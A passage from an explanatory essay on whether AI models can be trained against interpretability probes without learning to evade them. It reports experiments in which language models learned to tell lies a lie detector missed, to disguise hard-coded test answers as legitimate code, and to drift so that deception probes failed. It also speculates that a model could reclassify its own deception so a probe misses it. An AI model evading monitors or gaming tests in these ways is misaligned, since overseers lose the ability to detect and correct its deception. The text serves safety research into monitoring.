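The reward also affects the belief system more slowly, through what the learner observes. Prediction errors depend on those observations, and the learner's desires influence where it looks, what it reads and what it thinks about. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50 and avoid thinking too hard about what they are doing. Their belief system will then learn the belief from those stories. He explains confirmation bias similarly. If doubting a belief feels bad, so does the prospect of engaging with a good argument against it, and people therefore tend not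 to engage.

There is another route, because the brain also treats the score as sense data, and uses it along with appearance, smell and so on when it sorts things into categories. Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is more liable to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. A learner with a probe for deception might do something similar. If thoughts in the category "deception" reliably feel bad, the learner could come to class its own profitable omissions as tact, and the probe would then miss them without any change in the code that feeds it. (This application to probes is an extrapolation from Byrnes's account.)

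He doesn't think better engineering will remove these effects. An AI that can apply its full intelligence and motivation to directing its own thinking will be somewhat prone to motivated reasoning, and he doubts that an AI that can't do this will ever do innovative science at a human level. He expects a smart AGI to see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct most of the distortion. But those habits may do little for the interpretability system, which fails if it can't read the AGI's beliefs, even if they are perfectly accurate.

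Human compassion already shows some of these failures. Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" to mean the pleasure people feel when friends and people they admire seem happy, and the displeasure they feel when those people seem to suffer. In *Social drives 1* he lists five ways it can fail to respond to someone's suffering: people may not think about the sufferer at all, may think about them without viscerally registering them as a person, may see them as an enemy, may see them as unimportant, or may wrongly feel that they are doing well. The displeasure also gives people a motive to bring these failures about, most simply by looking away. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks they do so partly because of other drives, including anxiety and the pleasure of imagining that others see them as compassionate.

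That last pleasure is an example of what he calls "Approval Reward", which makes people want their friends and idols to think well of them. In *Social drives 2* he asks how well it works in unusual circumstances, such as extreme imbalances of power. He thinks that people feel at least a slight reluctance to break a norm even when they're sure nobody will find out, much as someone would stay anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. But people whose friends disapprove of their interests may find new friends, and powerful people can surround themselves with flunkies. An AGI with more control over its surroundings than any human would have more ways to do the same. In a reply under *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

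### How much the human example proves

One commenter under the February post suggested a simpler explanation of why compassion survives. An accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many things, so perhaps the brain's interpretability technique is just robust. Byrnes replied that he doesn't think it is that robust even in humans, and that it would be hopeless without the separation between beliefs and desires. Usefulness explains why the model stays accurate, but the failure that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe would leave the model accurate and hide it from the detector. Byrnes gives the example of smart autistic adults, many of whom, as he understands it, learned in early childhood to avoid eye contact and other triggers of social reactions that overwhelmed them. They know perfectly well when someone is angry, but they don't have the snap reaction that other people have.

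He had been more positive in the Goodfire thread, where he called human compassion "generally pretty robust" because it doesn't go away with age. The two statements are compatible, since a reaction can last a lifetime and still often fail to occur when it should. In an AGI, though, such failures matter a great deal, because a single serious plan that goes undetected could be disastrous.

Another commenter asked why the brain's system should be called "interpretability" and what distinguishes it from any other system in the brain. Byrnes answered with the broad definition described earlier, and he agreed that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with one more output. This doesn't affect his main argument, which is about which parameters the reward updates. But it weakens the comparison with real probes, because the brain's system evolved along with the rest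 of the brain, whereas researchers fit probes to networks that were trained for something else.

A third commenter doubted that the brain has such a system for other minds. They could imagine one for spatial tasks, where a reward function might track an object's position in a three-dimensional model, but not for anything as complicated as caring about what others feel. Byrnes did not reply. Elsewhere he has proposed a specific circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but he says under *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the cell groups that would mark someone as friend or enemy. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he writes that his "armchair hypothesizing" needs experimental data, especially maps of the brain's connections.

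If this commenter is right, the arithmetic in the worked example still holds because it depends only on the update rules. But Byrnes would lose his best evidence that a highly capable learner can work this way and that its readings can stay useful for decades.

### Giving a language model the separation

A commenter called cloud suggested that gradient routing might separate beliefs from desires in language models. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method to control which parts of a network learn from which data. For each training example, the researcher assigns a weight to each connection in the network's computation and multiplies the gradient there by that weight. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks the gradient. In practice, the researchers applied these sets of weights, called masks, to the activations of a few chosen layers, and most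 masks contained only ones and zeros.

Cloud's idea is to let updates from interpretability-based rewards reach only the "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". In the worked example, the mask would be 1 on $w$ and 0 on $b$. In a crude version for a language model, a probe would read layer 20 and the reward would update only the layers above it. Training on the reward then couldn't change the activations at layer 20 for any fixed text. The model could still learn to write different text, so the selection in Byrnes's correction would remain. The upper layers might also learn to work out a deception that never appears at layer 20. The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* also kept the readings stable, but only because the probes didn't read the new model's own activations.

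As cloud acknowledges, nobody knows whether a language model has separate parameters for desires. If it doesn't, developers would have to create the division without making the model much less capable. They might have to impose it during pretraining, or might be able to use interpretability afterward to find out where to put the masks. Cloud also asks whether any such scheme would robustly avoid optimizing against interpretability "through a more circuitous route".

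Another commenter proposed optimizing the model's prompt instead of its parameters, as in the paper *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. An automated process rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the task, and people then read the prompt to see what was learned. They can accept it, edit it or change the training setup and start again. They give no feedback on alignment until the end, so training doesn't reward hiding anything from them. It also favors clear instructions, because the model has to be able to follow the prompt. The commenter assumes that people can read such a prompt about as well as the model can. That is probably reasonable for current models as long as the prompt stays in English, but perhaps not for much more capable ones.

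## What happens when language models are trained with probes

Byrnes rejects this kind of training for language models on theoretical grounds, but researchers have tried it. In three experiments, they let a probe's readings influence a language model's rewards, and each experiment produced a more honest or more accurate model under some settings. In two of them, other settings produced a model that kept misbehaving and evaded the probe. None of the experiments sent a gradient through the probe into the model, so they are evidence only about indirect pressure.

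### Rewarding undetected lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a setting where lying is rewarded. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, a true answer and a lie. In one example, the model works for an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children. A user identified as the CFO asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie is that nothing has.

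The researchers imagined a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer the lies because they don't recognize them, and expensive reviewers, who do. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive reviewers see. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, fitted to 5% of the data. A lie that it misses earns 2, a true answer earns 1, and a lie that it catches earns −1. A standard formula turns these rewards into simulated preferences, so that an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time. (The same formula gives a detected lie a 12% chance of beating the truth, although the paper states 5%.)

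They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on these preferences in two ways. The first was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a reward model fitted to the preferences scored them. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which used only the prepared pairs of answers.

Under GRPO, the result depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. With a detector that caught 95%, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 22% for the original model. With one that caught 57%, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Trained models went from mostly honest to mostly deceptive as the share of lies caught fell below about 70%.

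A little arithmetic shows that these models had learned to evade the detector. If the detector catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to it earns on average

$$-1 \cdot t + 2(1 - t) = 2 - 3t$$

At $t = 0.7$ this is −0.1, well below the reward of 1 for a true answer. Indiscriminate lying yields a higher expected reward than honesty only if $t$ is below one third. The GRPO models lied at much higher values of $t$, so they must have favored lies that went undetected.

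The honesty of models trained with good detectors is harder to explain, since an undetected lie still earned a reward of 2. It is partly because the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to recognize them. When Cundy and Gleave gave a reward model the exact rewards to learn from, the detector had to catch more lies to keep the trained model honest. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn to recognize undetected lies, so 90% accuracy could be enough at this size but not for a larger model. But detectors also improve with model size, and tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

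Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies. DPO never tries out new answers, so it gets little information about which lies work. But algorithms that do try new answers usually train better models, and a developer who chose DPO would give up some of that advantage.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more lies, but catching over 99% of them meant flagging more than 10% of true answers. In the main experiment, expensive reviewers cleared those answers. In preliminary runs without this review, lying increased again once the detector caught more than 90% of lies. This matters for using a probe score directly as a reward, because nobody would correct its false alarms.

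### How the KL penalty helps

The penalty for moving away from the starting model, mentioned earlier, also affected whether the models lied. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities $\pi(y)$ have moved from the starting model's $\pi_0(y)$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Training then maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and it gets large if the model often writes things that the starting model almost never wrote.

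Suppose the starting model is honest 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise tells a lie that the detector misses. (These odds are invented, but the rewards are the ones above.) A model that always told that lie would have a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, from the starting model. The resulting penalty is 0.69 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is less than the extra reward of 1 for lying, and 1.38 at $\beta = 0.2$, which is more. By the closed form given earlier, the best policy is a mixture in both cases, lying about 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 13% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$. A modest change in $\beta$ can therefore determine whether training produces a model that usually lies.

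The experiments showed a similar pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, models trained with $\beta$ below 0.05 told undetected lies in roughly 90% of their answers, and raising $\beta$ brought lying down toward zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, $\beta$ mattered much less. At the lowest values of $\beta$, every answer also followed nearly the same template. The starting model would hardly ever have written that template, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes it more heavily.

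This protection depends on an honest starting model. It also limits every other change from training, including useful ones. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of $\beta$. Even so, Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong penalty, along with a detector that catches over 90% of lies, an algorithm that explores little, and a held-out monitor to check for evasion.

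### Probes that fail without any pressure

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a more natural kind of deception in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Their models had to write a Python function and could see the test that would grade it. A model could therefore cheat by hard-coding the expected answer, and a probe lowered the reward when it detected deception.

The researchers distinguished two ways for a cheating model to get a low probe score. A model with an obfuscated policy writes different text, typically presenting the cheat as legitimate, and this text scores low even when the original model reads it. A model with obfuscated activations writes text that would still score high in the original model, but the trained model represents it differently. One can tell the two apart by running the trained model's text through the original model, much as Prasad and colleagues did to compute their rewards.

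Larger KL and probe penalties made honest models substantially more likely. For all four models in the study, high enough penalties produced honest models that passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat, so the KL penalty didn't have to reduce performance on this task. With weaker penalties, obfuscated policies often had lower probe scores than honest ones, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest score would often have picked one that cheated.

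Ordinary training, rather than the probe penalty, turned out to cause obfuscated activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models without a probe penalty in an environment where a penalty on long answers made hard-coding the most rewarding strategy. They measured general deception probes by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, which they call representation drift. Ordinary training also made a frozen probe less reliable in the coding experiment described earlier.

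The models also became more likely to say that hard-coding was acceptable, with the share of responses endorsing it rising from 10–40% to 45–65%. The models had plausibly stopped treating the cheat as deceptive, so a general deception probe no longer applied to it. Refitting the general probes on the trained model didn't solve the problem. A new probe fitted to examples of hard-coding itself separated cheating from honest solutions perfectly, so the information was still present in a linearly readable form.

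This result is awkward for the rule against training on a detector, because the rule would have allowed this training run, and the run ruined the general probes anyway. Adding a probe penalty didn't make the drift larger. Fitting a new probe isn't a fully satisfying remedy either, because a developer can fit one to hard-coding only after finding examples of it, and a model's worst behavior may be one that nobody has found yet.

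A probe penalty can still affect activations indirectly, by favoring cheats whose activations the probe misses. This could matter more on tasks where honest solutions are hard to find. Refitting the probe during training made little difference to how often the models became honest.

### Hallucinations and a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. They used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled claims for the probes by checking them with web search. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it. Reward probes then grade the retractions and corrections by reading a frozen copy of the original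 model.

Prasad and colleagues reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of the improvement came from the system around the model, which monitored its answers and inserted corrections as it wrote. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate after a correction was inserted, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same system reduced hallucinations by about 31% with the original model, without this training.

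Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its lower error rate didn't come from saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of cases, so there was no obvious loss of quality.

Whether the probes still worked after training has to be judged separately for each set. The reward never used the probes that find and flag false claims. On the trained model's own activations, about 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims while corrections were being inserted into the text. Their AUC in validation was 0.94, but AUC is a different measure and the validation conditions were easier, so comparing these figures doesn't show how much training weakened the probes.

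The reward probes are more interesting because training did optimize against them. The researchers used the probes to pick the best of 32 attempts at a correction, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked attempts correctly, although it comes from a single training run.

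In Goodfire's own summary of the work, Prasad and colleagues go further and write that changing behavior proved far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't really support that comparison, because the probes read the frozen copy and training therefore didn't reward the model for changing its representations. The result does show that representations drifted little enough on this task for the old probes to keep working. The model could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes on the frozen copy, but Gemini's checks suggest that it mostly learned to write better corrections. The paper acknowledges that more optimization might change this.

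The task was also favorable, because nothing rewarded the model for making things up and a model that doubts a claim can easily retract it. By contrast, Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth, and hard-coding was a shortcut to passing tests. This fits the earlier finding that monitoring works less well when the reward for the output conflicts with the penalty for what the monitor detects.

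### Whether to pursue the method

Neel Nanda argues for more research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He starts from the fact that all training optimizes some imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason why training on behavior should be fine and training on internals forbidden. He thinks gradient descent usually takes the easiest route. If a model can do well on a task only by breaking the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If a good solution is also available, the probe only needs to be harder to break than the good solution is to learn. The three experiments are broadly consistent with this, since the models became honest when evading the probe was hard or brought no extra reward.

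In his February 2026 post, Nanda listed several open questions, including how much harder it is for training to break a probe when gradients don't flow through it, and whether researchers can fit a new probe after training a model against a frozen one. *The Obfuscation Atlas* gives an encouraging answer to the second question for one kind of cheating, but nobody has shown that the answer holds for deception that developers can't label.

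Goodfire has a more ambitious program than using probes as rewards. It wants to break the gradient down into concepts that people can recognize, then keep some and discard others. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does math while talking like a pirate. Training on that text would teach both habits, and Goodfire wants to keep only the math. Deleting the pirate direction fails, because the model still learns to talk like a pirate in another way. The company says that other algorithms can filter out the pirate talk without "fighting" gradient descent, and that some have held up so far in its experiments.

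A critic in the thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* replied that this helps only if people can identify and correctly interpret every component, and that otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The failure of simple deletion is an example. The obfuscated policies in the coding experiment are similar, since those models found text that the probe didn't cover. But the critic's claim doesn't hold for every training run. Taufeeque and colleagues also had an imperfect probe, and their models stopped cheating when the penalties were large enough.

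Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that developers need a held-out detector. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for a stricter rule, that developers should also avoid training on anything remotely similar to the measure they keep for testing. Similarity is hard to judge. Two detectors might miss the same misbehavior from the start, or they might start with different weaknesses and both get worse when developers train against one. The drift in the coding experiment adds another difficulty, because a general deception probe could fail even if it were completely separate from the reward.

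Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute during training, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Slower, more expressive tools would test the finished model, perhaps including activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire admits that interpretability tools may rest on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It also says that all such solutions are hypothetical for now and would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

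Schoen doubts that companies would wait for such tests. In his comment under Nanda's post, he predicts that they will use any technique that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already proved that it causes obfuscation. He considers this burden of proof backward. The tools are also getting easier to buy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes a research platform that Goodfire built for itself and now sells for $1,000 a month.

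Nanda answers that other researchers could easily check whether a method causes obfuscation, and that he would probably assign the project to a junior researcher himself. He adds that anyone who found some obfuscation would still have to show that the method fails at its purpose, or that the tool it breaks was useful for auditing models in the first place. He isn't sure that today's tools are useful for this, and writes that "we don't have lie detectors that I trust".
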